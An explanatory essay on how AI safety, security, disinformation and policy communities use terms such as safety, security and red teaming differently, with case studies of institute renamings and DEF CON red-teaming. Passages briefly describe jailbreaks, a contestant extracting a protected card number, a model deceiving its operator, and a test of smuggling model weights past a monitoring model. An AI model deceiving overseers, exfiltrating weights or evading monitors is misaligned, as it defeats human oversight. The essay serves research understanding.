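# How AI security, AI safety, disinformation research and policy use the same words differently

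## The communities and the ways one word can mislead

Several professions study the harm that artificial intelligence (AI) systems can do or suffer, using much the same vocabulary. Safety, security, red teaming, jailbreak, manipulation and chain of thought appear in machine learning papers, cybersecurity advisories, reports on foreign propaganda and draft laws. The professions took these terms from different places and often use them to mean different things. A reader from one profession can therefore follow every sentence of a document from another and still misunderstand what its writers found. For instance, red teaming means testing something by acting as its opponent, but a security engineer and an AI developer may picture different opponents.

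People disagree about how much damage these differences in meaning do. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a field-wide research agenda, ranks a standard taxonomy ninth among its proposals for cost-effectiveness, on the grounds that communities read the key terms differently. Some sociologists and historians of science have found groups that worked together well without agreeing on what their shared terms meant.

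### Four communities

The four groups below are simplifications, and many people belong to two of them. The groups differ in what they want to protect, whom or what they fear, and what evidence convinces them.

Machine learning researchers build systems that learn from data. They now focus largely on the large language model (LLM), a model that learns to predict text and that underlies current chatbots and AI agents. The AI safety researchers among them want to protect people from the system itself. In *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) define AI safety as a system's ability to avoid unintended harm despite uncertainty about its inputs, goals, training data or surroundings; the "adversary", they write, is often just complexity. In this community, alignment is the attempt to make a system's goals match what people intend, and a guardrail is any training, filter or rule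 meant to stop a model from producing certain outputs or taking certain actions. Researchers' evidence is usually the rate at which a model misbehaves on a fixed set of prompts, so they count a fall from ten in a hundred to one in a hundred as progress.

A cybersecurity practitioner may be unimpressed by the same result, because an attacker can try a hundred times. This community protects assets from people. An asset can be the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work), the training data, the computers it runs on, or some function the system performs. Practitioners start from a threat model, a statement of who the attacker is, what they want and what they can do. A vulnerability is a weakness that such an attacker can exploit to violate the system's security policy, traditionally by compromising its confidentiality, integrity or availability. The most persuasive evidence is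 a working attack, which can outweigh a long record of failed attempts.

Lin and colleagues illustrate the two habits of mind with a message. Alice sends Bob a message *m* with a checksum, *S* = CRC(*m*), a short number that anyone can compute from the text. Bob receives *m′* and tests whether CRC(*m′*) = *S*. If noise on the line has corrupted the message, the two numbers will almost certainly differ. But if Eve alters the message on purpose, she can recompute the checksum for her version and send both on, and Bob's test will succeed. To detect her change, Alice and Bob need a message authentication code, *S* = MAC(*m*, *k*), which depends on a secret key *k* that only they hold. With either method, Bob can truthfully report that he verified the message's integrity, but a reader worried about deliberate tampering should be reassured only if he used the authentication code.

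Researchers on disinformation and cognitive security protect the ability of people, and of whole publics, to form their own judgements. Cognitive security most often means defending that ability against hostile influence. The opponents are states, their proxies, and firms that sell influence. The EU's diplomatic service calls the foreign variety foreign information manipulation and interference (FIMI). The term refers to coordinated manipulative behaviour, so a campaign can qualify even if its individual posts are true. Analysts look for traces of coordination, such as accounts that publish identical text within seconds of each other, and then try to identify who runs the network. Finding out whether the campaign changed anyone's mind is a separate and harder task that requires surveys and experiments. These researchers treat an LLM mainly as a tool that opponents use to target people.

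Policy makers (legislators, regulators, standards bodies and the staff of government institutes) have the widest remit. They protect the public, legal rights, markets and national security against anyone to whom a rule can assign responsibility, whether a developer, a company that deploys the system or a user. They need evidence that an official can file and defend in court or before a committee, so they favour test reports, incident notifications and expert testimony over raw experimental results. They also use words differently from everyone else, because a definition in a statute determines people's legal obligations to one another. A company that falls under a statutory term has to comply with it or litigate, and cannot simply redefine it as a researcher could in the next paper.

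Safety and security differ in more than vocabulary, so two researchers, one from each field, who agreed on every definition would still ask for different tests. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compares what each field sets out to protect, its threat model and how it frames problems, and traces the differences through to governance and liability.

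### One word for two things, two words for one, and real disagreement

Psychologists have named some of these confusions, because they measure things they cannot observe directly and have to rely on the questionnaire's label. The jingle fallacy is the assumption that two things are the same because they have the same name. *Detecting jingle and jangle fallacies* (Hanfstingl, Oberleiter and colleagues, 2024) traces it to Edward Thorndike's 1904 book on mental and social measurement. Truman Kelley added the jangle fallacy, the assumption that two things differ because their names do, in a 1927 book on educational measurement. His example was "intelligence" and "achievement", which he thought were names for the same phenomenon.

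*Escaping the Jingle-Jangle Jungle* gives modern examples from personality research. Two scales are both called "orderliness", but one includes the statement "I do unexpected things" and the other "I can never find anything". A spontaneous person with a tidy desk would score quite differently on the two. Conversely, psychologists treat "grit" and "conscientiousness" as separate traits, though their measures may capture the same one.

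"AI security" is one of AI's own jingles. As *AI Security Priorities* points out, it may refer to protecting AI systems from cyber threats or to what advanced AI means for national security. A foundation that announces a fund for AI security could receive some proposals about stolen model weights and others about the military balance. This is a collision, in which two communities use one word for different things and a member of one can misread the other. A jingle can also occur within a single community. *Rigor in AI* (2025) lists what AI researchers have meant when they write that a model "hallucinates". Some mean that the output is nonsense, some that it contains factual errors, some that it goes beyond the input or beyond the training data, and some mean a mixture. Two hallucination rates may therefore not be comparable even when both come from machine learning groups.

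One jangle involves images that someone has altered slightly so that a classifier gets them wrong. Machine learning researchers call such an image an adversarial example. Security researchers use the term "evasion attack" because they focus on the person who submits the image. Lin and colleagues, who know both literatures, use the security term and cite a machine learning paper with "adversarial examples" in its title. A newcomer who searched for only one of the terms would miss some of the relevant work and might solve a problem that had already been solved.

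People can disagree in substance over one word, as they do with "alignment." It can mean alignment with a particular user or with the values of society at large. If the two camps adopted separate terms, user alignment and social alignment, they would no longer misunderstand each other, but they would still have to decide which of the two a company should build when a user wants something that most of society would object to. That disagreement is about ethics and power, so defining terms won't settle it. A rough way to check whether a dispute is only about a word is to replace the word with two longer phrases and see whether anything is left to argue about.

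The jingle is probably the hardest of these situations to notice from inside. *Beyond redundancy* finds that psychologists have concentrated on jangles, partly because standard statistical tools can show that two measures overlap, and have neglected jingles, where shared labels hide real differences. Hanfstingl and colleagues suggest a detector for both, though they add that nobody has built one yet. It would flag a possible jingle when studies with the same specifications (theory, method, design) keep giving different results, and a possible jangle when studies with different specifications give results more alike than chance allows. Psychologists have had names for these problems for about a century, so it is doubtful that naming the problem in AI will be enough to fix it.

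### Why loose words persist

Words that mean different things to different communities may be useful as well as harmful, and two accounts from the study of science explain why people might keep using them.

Star and Griesemer (1989), in *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects*, examined the early decades of the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology at Berkeley. Annie Alexander, a wealthy amateur naturalist, founded and paid for it. Joseph Grinnell, its first director, wanted data for his theories about how the environment limits where species live. They relied on amateur collectors who enjoyed camping and wanted to preserve California, on trappers who wanted money, and on university administrators who judged the museum by the funds and prestige it brought in. Alexander complained that trappers could hardly be talked out of clubbing their catch on the head, which broke the skulls.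 These groups built an important research collection without ever agreeing on what the work was for, and Star and Griesemer conclude that cooperation does not require consensus.

Star and Griesemer's explanation is the boundary object, something that several groups use, flexible enough for each to adapt to its own needs and robust enough to stay recognisable to all. It is loosely structured in common use and tightly structured within each group. One example was California, which the amateurs mapped with campsites and trails, while the biologists filled the same outline with shaded ecological "life zones". Each group could do its own work and still refer to the same place. Another was the idea of a species. No specimen matches the description exactly, and Star and Griesemer think the description served everyone because it was fairly vague. They also count standardised forms and repositories,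 such as the specimen collection, from which people could take what they needed without first agreeing on a purpose.

Grinnell's forms required collectors to record where they caught each animal, including the altitude and county, and his instructions even covered punctuation. He was strict about how people did the work but let them disagree about why. On Star and Griesemer's account, the museum needed both these strict methods and objects that people could interpret differently. Star (2010), in *Ceci n’est pas un objet-frontière !*, objected that much of the literature had focused on flexible interpretation and neglected the rest of the model, and she warned that boundary objects are not useful at every scale. To call "AI safety" a boundary object, then, one would also have to find a counterpart to Grinnell's notebook, some procedure or record that the communities follow or fill in the same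 way whatever they think the term means.

Peter Galison's *Trading Zone* starts from physics, where theorists, experimenters and instrument makers have their own journals and conferences and may use even terms such as mass and energy in significantly different ways. He thinks this disunity makes physics more stable, since a break in theory need not coincide with a break in instruments or experiment. To explain how the groups communicate, he borrows from anthropologists who study trade. Two peoples can agree on rules of exchange even if the goods, and the exchange itself, mean quite different things to each. Galison calls the place where they coordinate locally, which is partly physical and partly symbolic, a trading zone. Contact languages can develop there, from a jargon that serves one function, through a pidgin, to a creole rich enough for poetry. In a talk recorded in Joho the Blog's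 *Berkman Lunch* (2007), Galison gave the example of wartime radar, where engineers taught physicists to treat the problem as one of supplying a black box, a component that colleagues can use without knowing what is inside.

One weakness of the analogy is that physicists and engineers already share a good deal of mathematics, training and equipment, which may explain their success better than any pidgin does. An analyst of Russian propaganda and an engineer who trains language models have much less in common. Both accounts also describe people in regular contact, who could correct one another when a specimen or a component turned out wrong. A legislator who reads a number in a published test report usually has no such chance, so vagueness probably does more harm in that case.

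*Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026) argues that vagueness can cause problems even among colleagues. The Chinese word *anquan* translates both "safety" and "security". Chinese engineers know the difference, the paper argues, but they have to explain it afresh each time, so it never becomes part of keywords, course modules, standards or review checklists. The paper proposes a separate word, *anbaoxing*, for security. In support, it cites Star's own later work with Geoffrey Bowker on how classifications that enter a workflow shape what an organisation records and overlooks.

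### A test for distortion

It is much harder to show that a difference in meaning changed anything than to find one. To support a claim that mismatched vocabulary has distorted an assessment, a law or a piece of research, a researcher needs to identify a decision or finding, such as a statutory clause, a published risk rating or a refused grant, and a term behind it that somebody misread. The researcher also needs some reason to think that the outcome would have been different if that person had read the term correctly.

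Suppose an official approves a chatbot for a public service because the developer reports that testers found "no vulnerabilities". The testers only tried to make the model produce offensive text, but the official believes they tried to break into the software around it. This case involves both a decision and a misread term, but the misreading would have changed nothing if the ministry had already signed the contract and nobody was going to reopen it. The requirement of a misreading also excludes deliberate vagueness, since negotiators who settle on a loose word when they cannot agree on a tighter one have understood each other well enough.

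The strongest evidence for a distortion comes from documents, such as successive drafts of a bill, a published correction, or minutes in which a committee discovers that its members meant different things. Such records are rare because a misreading that nobody notices is never corrected, so their absence is weak evidence that no distortion occurred. The next strongest evidence is participants' reports in interviews, surveys or memoirs. Participants know things that were never written down, but they also tidy up their memories, and misunderstanding is a more comfortable explanation for a failed project than most.

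The weakest grade of evidence is inference by commentators, who observe that two communities define a word differently and conclude that harm must have followed. Much of the writing on AI terminology does this. Lin and colleagues warn that without a clear line between safety and security, research becomes diluted and policy misaligned, but they do not name a research programme or law that this has happened to. *AI Security Priorities* makes the more careful claim that unclear terms "could" degrade public discussion. Commentators who propose their own taxonomy also benefit if the confusion is seen as serious, which is a reason to ask them for examples of actual harm.

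## Safety and security

Engineers distinguished safety from security long before anyone applied either word to AI. ISO/IEC Guide 51, which international committees follow when they write safety standards, defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, where risk combines the probability and severity of harm. This definition covers harm that nobody intends. Brakes can be unsafe because a part wears out, a designer overlooked a case, or drivers predictably press the wrong pedal. A self-driving car can be unsafe with nothing broken, if its cameras work as built but miss a pedestrian in heavy rain. Security engineers start from somebody who wants to do damage, such as a thief, a saboteur or a dishonest member of staff. ISO/IEC 27000 accordingly defines information security in terms of confidentiality, integrity and availability.

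*此安全非彼安全* (*Not All Anquan Is the Same*), a Wuhan University paper by Zhao (2026), reviews these standards and takes a shorter definition of the two terms from the researchers Bloomfield and Rushby. Safety concerns the harm a system can do to its surroundings, and security concerns the harm its surroundings can do to the system.

Engineers have two rules for distinguishing safety from security, one about intent (accident or adversary) and one about direction (who or what gets hurt). The rules usually agree, but they conflict when someone uses a working machine to hurt a third person. If a man deliberately drives a car into a crowd, the case falls under security by intent, because he means to do harm, and under safety by direction, because he hurts the crowd rather than the car. Language models make such cases common, because a chatbot may help a poisoner without malfunctioning.

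### Other meanings in AI

Many AI researchers first used "safety" to mean the prevention of catastrophe. Lin and colleagues trace this use to discussions in the mid-2000s about hypothetical machines with general or superhuman intelligence, which people feared might pursue the wrong goals. An influential 2016 paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, moved the word back towards engineering by focusing on accidents, and treated security as a separate but closely related field. Social media companies had set up "trust and safety" departments to remove abuse and fraud, and people with that background call a chatbot safe if it does not produce slurs or encourage self-harm. A manufacturer that puts a model into a medical device uses the word in the engineering sense, to mean product safety. *AI Safety* (2024), a critique of the term, objects that if "safe" only means that software works as expected,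 it restates the familiar need for quality control. The critique also warns that harm built into social structures could pass as safe if nobody can see it, because the term does not oblige developers to be transparent.

*What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues that a project should count as AI safety research if, and only if, its purpose is to prevent or lessen harm from AI. This would include work to fix a loan-scoring model that quietly turns down good applicants from one district, even if the model causes no catastrophe, produces no offensive output and meets its specification. The paper uses conceptual engineering, which asks what a word should mean rather than how people use it. It criticises the tendency among safety researchers to think mainly about catastrophes from future systems and to treat the field as a branch of safety engineering. Under the broad definition, it argues, work on bias,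 misinformation and privacy is continuous with work on the field's traditional topics. However, a term that covers every harm gives funders little help in choosing among them.

"Security" can refer to protecting AI systems, to national security, or to protecting other people from someone who uses a system. One event can involve all three. A foreign intelligence service that steals a model's weights has breached the developer's computers, acquired a tool for attacking others and perhaps shifted the military balance. People discussing the theft can therefore switch between these meanings without noticing.

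The *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific survey that governments commissioned after the 2023 AI Safety Summit, defines safety broadly and security narrowly. In its second edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) define a safe system as one that is unlikely to cause harm, "whether through malicious misuse or system malfunctions", and a secure system as one that resists technical interference, such as cyberattacks or leaks of its source code. Lin and colleagues criticise the 2025 edition for using "safety" this broadly, though they grant that an umbrella term can be useful in public discussion.

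The definition is broad, but it does not cover everything in the report. Besides malicious use and malfunctions, Bengio and colleagues assess "systemic" risks, including effects on jobs and on human autonomy. For example, a translator can lose her job to a chatbot that is neither misused nor malfunctioning. In other respects, the 2026 edition is narrower than its predecessor, since it leaves out bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright to concentrate on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities. A reader could not tell from the title alone that the report includes systemic risks but omits these topics.

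### The argument from intent

Lin and colleagues propose to settle the matter with one criterion, whether anybody means to cause the harm. Their argument runs roughly as follows.

1. In established engineering, safety means protection from unintentional harm, and security means protection from intentional harm.
2. The two kinds of harm have different origins and call for different tools, as the checksum and the authentication code do.
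3. AI systems learn, act with some autonomy and behave in ways nobody planned. This complicates both kinds of threat but does not abolish the difference between them.
4. If people blur the words, they will match research, money and rules to the wrong threats.

They conclude that AI safety should deal with unintended harm, and AI security with intentional attacks on a system's data, algorithms or operations.

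The argument depends mostly on the second premise, which is also the most convincing. The first is true of one engineering tradition but leaves out the rule about direction. The conclusion also does not fully follow, because the premises concern intentional harm in general, while the definition of AI security covers only attacks on the AI system itself. It is unclear how to classify harm that someone causes intentionally without attacking the system.

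Three cases test the criterion against the alternatives.

| Case | Intent, as in Lin and colleagues | Direction of harm, as in Zhao | Glossary of Bengio and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user extracts weapon instructions | Safety if the model simply answers; security if the user has to defeat a guardrail | Safety | Safety (misuse) |
| A model deceives its operator | Safety | Safety | Safety (malfunction) |
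| An attacker poisons training data | Security | Security, and safety if the model then injures someone | Security, and safety if harm becomes likely |

Weapon instructions can fall under either safety or security. In their summary of chatbot risks, Lin and colleagues list harmful instructions under safety and the bypassing of safety filters under security. The same dangerous text would then be a safety problem if the chatbot gave it on request and a security problem if the user had to bypass a filter to get it. They also divide the defences, listing content filters under safety and "circuit breakers", which interrupt harmful output inside the model, under security. A developer may well need both against the same user. Lin and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty in a figure caption, where they write that misuse often lies at the intersection.

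All three definitions put the deceptive model under safety, but that label is a poor guide to what to do about it. Lin and colleagues class misaligned goals with accidents because no human intends the harm. However, the tools for accidents assume that faults do not adapt to avoid detection, and a deceptive model may. Researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute use tools from both safety and security. The institute's *Our Research Agenda* describes borrowing fault tree analysis from the nuclear and aviation industries, a method that works backwards from an accident to the failures that could combine to cause it. The researchers also built a test of whether a model can smuggle out another model's weights during a legitimate task without a monitoring model noticing, much like a test for an employee suspected of theft.

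This counts against the second premise, because no person intends the harm, yet addressing it still requires a security engineer's tools. Lin and colleagues could reply that the model itself is the adversary. *AI Security Priorities*, for example, includes agents that attack their own hosting infrastructure. But then the boundary between the fields would depend on whether a model can have intentions, which is a harder question than the one Lin and colleagues set out to answer.

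Lin and colleagues' example of a security failure is an attacker slipping false examples into the training set of a diagnostic system. Their matching example of a safety failure is a system that misreads an X-ray because of a flaw in the image. The radiologist sees a wrong diagnosis in both cases and will not know which kind of failure it is until somebody has traced the cause. The distinction then helps in choosing a remedy, because more varied training images may fix an accidental error, but an attacker can adapt to that fix.

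Critics of a strict division point out that one event can be both a security breach and a safety failure, as when a hacker takes over a car and it crashes. Lin and colleagues accept this. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* argues that risk managers need both perspectives, but notes that the two can conflict technically. For example, training a model to withstand attacks can reduce its accuracy on ordinary inputs.

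Zhao answers that things which interact still need separate names, and gives the example of an automated vehicle. The manufacturer presents a safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle's risks are acceptable, and claims to have dealt with every hazardous scenario it identified. But an attacker could bypass the signature check on software updates and install one that changes how the vehicle perceives the road. This security threat would defeat the safety claim. Reviewers who asked only about "safety problems" might check the list of hazards and never ask for evidence about the signature check. Zhao's argument is convincing for cars, where safety and security are already separate professions with their own standards. It is less convincing for language models, where one round of training may have to prevent both innocent and malicious misuse.

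### Two institutes change their names

The UK founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) defined AI safety as understanding, preventing and mitigating harms from AI, "deliberate or accidental", and AI security as protecting AI systems from malicious attack. The institute's scope included both. Its early evaluations were to prioritise capabilities useful to criminals and weapon makers, effects on society (including biased outputs and systemic discrimination), the strength of safeguards, and loss of human control.

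On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the Technology Secretary in a new government, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would be renamed the AI Security Institute. According to the UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would not focus on "bias or freedom of speech". It would set up a joint team with the Home Office to study criminal misuse, including AI-made images of child sexual abuse, and would work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. In a letter to a parliamentary committee chair ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote that his department was handling bias through other programmes, and that he had told the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, open or closed. He also acknowledged the risk that harm might come "from the models themselves"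 rather than from people misusing them.

Ministers presented all this as continuity. Kyle said in the release that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had focused on security from the start. Kyle's written statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute* (2025), described the priorities as ones the team had "always focussed on". That is hard to reconcile with the 2023 paper, which listed bias among the first things to evaluate. But freedom of speech was not among the four evaluation priorities, so the government was not ending a programme when it ruled that subject out.

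The new name is odder still given the government's own definitions, which in 2023 had put deliberate harms from AI, such as chemical weapons, fraud and abuse images, under safety. "Security" in the new title meant national security and protection from crime, but some readers understood it differently. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK's AI Safety Institute Rebrands Amid Government Strategy Shift* told its cybersecurity readers that the institute would now be "dedicated to developing strategies to counter AI cyber threats", although the official release had listed cyber-attacks as one concern among several. This is a documented confusion between the two meanings, but a minor one, since the article also mentioned abuse images and there is no sign that any decision depended on the misreading. AI Now's *Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*, from a research institute critical of the industry,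 interpreted the change as a turn towards using advanced AI in defence, which was more a worry about policy than a confusion about a word.

The new name probably did not cause the loss of the work on bias. Bengio and colleagues dropped bias from their 2026 report but kept "Safety" in the title. By its own account, the renamed institute still does a good deal of work unrelated to cyberattacks or crime, including work on alignment, the control of misaligned systems, and the resilience of society as AI spreads. Its societal resilience team responds to problems such as chatbots that have influenced young people towards self-harm. Ministers decided which subjects to keep, and could have made the same choices under either name. The name may still affect who applies for jobs there and what outsiders expect, but the official statements contain no evidence either way.

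On 3 June 2025, the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a name that contains neither "safety" nor "security". It remained within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security", but also promised that AI systems would meet national security standards. The centre would make voluntary agreements with developers, test for "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons, and examine rival countries' systems for hidden backdoors. It would also resist "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology and work to ensure US dominance of international standards.

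The department did not name any work it was ending, so it is harder to tell what the United States dropped than what Britain dropped. The list of tasks does not mention bias or loss of control, and the word "safety" appears in the announcement only in the old institute's name. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, writing for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, saw the core mission continuing under a new name. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities Not Semantics*, saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and global competitiveness. The testing duties support MacKenzie's view, while the duties on foreign regulation and standards support Carvao's, since no definition of safety or security would suggest such duties.

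By March 2026 the balance had shifted further towards Carvao's view. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) listed five areas of focus for the centre. Three concerned the adoption of AI at home, the adoption of American AI abroad and competition with China, and the other two were secure deployment and protecting American AI from adversaries. NIST has since changed its vocabulary again. A page updated on 30 September 2026 calls the centre CAISSI and refers to "frontier SI labs" (NIST, 2026), and NIST's news pages suggest that SI stands for "Super Intelligence".

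### *Anquan* in translation

The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so an ordinary translation of the British institute's name would be the same before and after the change, and Chinese readers could easily have missed it. The 2023 founding paper included both AI safety and AI security in the institute's scope, but an ordinary Chinese translation would use AI *anquan* for both.

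Zhao opens with the example of the renaming and gives others from engineering. "Security-informed safety", which means taking attacks into account in a safety case, becomes something like "*anquan*-informed *anquan*" in Chinese. Translators can add a qualifier, and Chinese has settled terms for functional safety, information security and cybersecurity, but it has no separate word for security in general. The qualifiers can also change in translation. Several Chinese vehicle standards have "information security" in their Chinese titles and "cybersecurity" in their English ones.

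Zhao would keep *anquan* for safety and use *anbaoxing* for security. The new term comes from *anbao*, which already means security in diplomacy, for instance in the name of a joint arrangement between China and Peru to protect Chinese staff and projects. Zhao prefers it to *anfang*, which suggests burglar alarms and video surveillance. Laws and standards would keep their official titles, and authors would add the new term beside them in papers, textbooks and project documents. Zhao considers established usage the most serious objection, but argues that it also makes the change more urgent, because the ambiguity passes into forms and databases, where people cannot clear it up in conversation. Another objection is that *anbao* does not sound like a computing term, and Zhao replies that "firewall" was originally a building term.

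For policy texts, the difficulty is greatest when translating into English. A translator has to render "AI *anquan*" in a Chinese document as either "AI safety" or "AI security", and readers can mistake that choice for the Chinese government's own. "AI safety" may suggest to a Western reader that Beijing shares a concern about catastrophic accidents, while "AI security" may suggest an interest in hackers or state power. The original may have meant either or both, or left the matter open. A reader who compares two translations could even mistake a difference between translators for a change in policy.

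How often this happens is unclear. Zhao's vehicle review is hypothetical, and the paper does not report a negotiation or a standard that went wrong because of the word. German has the same difficulty with *Sicherheit*, and engineers there often borrow the English words when they need to be exact. Zhao similarly recommends, as a first step, printing the English term in brackets the first time either concept appears. Translators of policy documents could do the reverse and print *anquan* beside whichever English word they chose, without waiting for anyone to adopt *anbao*.

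## Red teaming

People who test AI for safety and people who test it for security both call their work red teaming, but they differ on who the opponent is and what the opponent attacks. Some think red teaming doesn't need an opponent.

### From war games to computer networks

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the "red" in the term to the Prussian army, which in 1812 adopted a tabletop war game devised by a lieutenant, Georg Leopold von Reisswitz, and his son. Blue pieces stood for Prussian troops and red ones for the enemy. In the RAND Corporation's Cold War simulations for the US government, red stood for the Soviet Union. A red team in this sense has to think like the enemy, which is hard for people who have spent months writing their own side's plan.

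A second sense developed after the attacks of September 2001 and the intelligence failures in Iraq. The US Army set up a school at Fort Leavenworth that taught officers to question assumptions and argue against a consensus. A red team in this sense challenged the organisation's own groupthink and did not have to play an adversary.

Computer security adopted the first sense. The National Security Agency used red teams in the 1980s to assess classified systems, and in the 1990s organisations hired similar groups called "tiger teams". Security practitioners distinguish this work from penetration testing, which looks for weaknesses in a particular computer system. A red team chooses an attacker to imitate and goes after what that attacker would want, by whatever route is easiest. For example, penetration testers might spend two weeks on a bank's website and find nothing serious, while a red team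 gets customer records by ringing the help desk and pretending to be a locked-out employee. The exercise also shows whether anybody at the bank notices the attack. The team and its host agree on limits beforehand in rules of engagement, which cover the scope, the threat model and legal considerations (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025, *From Firewalls to Frontiers*).

### Prompting becomes red teaming

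The earliest AI red teams also came from security. AI Village, which runs AI events at the hacker convention DEF CON, reports in its *Generative Red Team Recap* that two researchers obtained the first machine learning entry in CVE, the public catalogue of security vulnerabilities, in 2019. The next year, Microsoft hired someone to lead its AI red team. That team at first looked mainly for traditional vulnerabilities and evasion attacks, according to *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025). It widened its scope as models became able to handle images and sound and gained access to outside tools.

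Language models made a much easier kind of attack possible. Anyone who can type can try to talk a chatbot past its guardrails (a jailbreak) without breaking into a computer. When developers organised people to do this, they began to call it red teaming. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) describes three kinds of team. OpenAI had subject experts probe GPT-4. Anthropic paid crowdworkers, who produced 38,961 attacks on an early version of Claude. DeepMind used language models to provoke bad replies from its model Gopher.

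Disinformation researchers use "red" in a sense closer to the military one, to mean the opponent, who in their field is the influence operator. DISARM, an open catalogue of influence techniques, has a red part for what operators do and a blue part for possible responses. In a rehearsal, one team may play the operator while election officials or journalists practise responding. Such an exercise tests people and institutions, and may not involve an AI model.

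### What testers have done under the name

Feffer and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University investigated whether "AI red teaming" referred to a single practice. They collected public reports on six exercises: Microsoft's on Bing Chat, OpenAI's on GPT-4, DeepMind's on Gopher, two by Anthropic on versions of Claude, and a public event at DEF CON. They also surveyed 104 research papers and read comments that companies, campaign groups and members of the public had sent to NIST as it prepared guidelines.

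All six exercises were called red teaming, but they had little else in common. Their purposes ranged from answering a specific question about national security to looking for "harmful" behaviour in general, and in some of Microsoft's early work, testers experimented freely to learn what the underlying model could do. Some experts got versions of a model without its guardrails, while crowds used the ordinary interface for programmers. Crowdworkers and visitors to live events had about 30 to 50 minutes per task, but two companies kept testing for six or seven months. Time limits affected what people found, because testers in a hurry returned to whichever risk quickly gave them a bad output. Developers published examples of bad outputs for only three of the exercises. All six exposed harmful behaviour, including some that more systematic methods seemed to have missed, and none led a developer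 to withhold its model.

Feffer and colleagues sorted the papers by the risks they dealt with. They called risks that people disagree about, such as hate speech, "dissentive", and risks that they thought everyone would recognise, such as leaks of private data, "consentive". Sixty-nine papers dealt only with dissentive risks, 19 only with consentive ones, 14 with both and two with neither. Some researchers assumed that the attacker could only type prompts, others that the attacker could poison the training data.

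The survey probably overstates how widely the term had spread. Feffer and colleagues searched for "jailbreak" as well as "red-teaming", because they considered the techniques similar in spirit, so some of the papers may never have called their work red teaming. Their sorting is also debatable, because they put material for phishing attacks among the things a model should never produce in any context, even though cyber red teams write phishing emails as part of their work.

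The comments to NIST are better evidence of confusion, since they come from people who do the work or want to regulate it. Google wrote that companies and others often used "red teaming" as a "catch-all", which it called confusing and potentially counter-productive. Many companies and civil society groups asked for a clear definition. Several commenters, including OpenAI and Mozilla, wanted NIST to distinguish tests of a model from tests of the whole system around it. OpenAI said it retests ChatGPT when the interface changes, even if the underlying model stays the same.

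Commenters also disagreed about who should do the testing. Google wanted external red-teaming only where "necessary and technologically feasible", while civil society groups wanted outsiders involved throughout. A shared definition would not settle this disagreement, because it concerns who gets access to a company's models. Feffer and colleagues report no case where misreading the term led to a bad decision. They conclude that red teaming may be valuable as a "big-tent idea", but that offering it as the answer to every worry about AI verges on "security theater". They note that they could study only what companies had chosen to disclose.

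For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming or worked closely with those who did. Two employees of outsourcing firms described it as imitating malicious attackers, and one of them spoke of finding security bugs in networks and systems. A tester inside a technology company said his job was to evaluate how systems and users react. A risk management expert compared the work to content moderation done in advance. On one social media company's four-person team, each member monitored outputs for a different set of keywords. In several organisations, the same people attacked a system and worked out how to repair it, a job that security teams traditionally split between red and blue teams.

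The sample is small and mostly young, and more than half of the participants had been red teaming for less than a year. Ren and colleagues also built in some of the variety by recruiting content moderators and product managers alongside red teamers. They left out two people who tested AI in textile manufacturing because that work did not concern harm to users. Even so, a client who ordered "red teaming" from two of these teams could get a search for software bugs from one and a report on offensive sentences from the other.

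### DEF CON, August 2023

The best-known AI red-teaming exercise grew out of a demonstration at DEF CON in 2022, where Sven Cattell, the founder of AI Village, set up image generators and let people break them. Visitors tested the models for racial and gender bias. Cattell showed them a thousand generated "surgeons" and a thousand "nurses" to make the bias visible. When one visitor repeated this with the prompt "good nurses", the model produced sexual images. Cattell came to see this as typical of the biggest risk with generative AI, which is that a model may do something harmful in response to an innocent request.

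A year later Cattell ran a much larger event with Austin Carson of the non-profit SeedAI and Rumman Chowdhury of the non-profit Humane Intelligence. In *Growing the Community of AI Hackers with the Generative Red Team*, they billed it as the largest live AI hacking event ever. According to the organisers' press release, Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*, 2,244 people tested language models from eight developers. They chose challenges from a board like the one in the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. KQED reported that contestants earned 20 points for eliciting a false claim about a historical political figure and 50 for eliciting bias against a particular group. In Michigan Public's *What happens when thousands of hackers try to break AI chatbots* (2023), one contestant talked a chatbot into giving away a fake credit card number that it was supposed to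 protect.

Officials, organisers and security specialists valued different things in the event. Writing for the White House science office, Mislove (2023) presented it in *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks* as part of the administration's effort to protect Americans "from harm and discrimination". Chowdhury told CyberScoop that the organisers wanted to address the complex ways the technology interacts with people. In their later report, which appears in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge*, the organisers emphasised the dataset, the largest semi-public collection of long conversations with several models.

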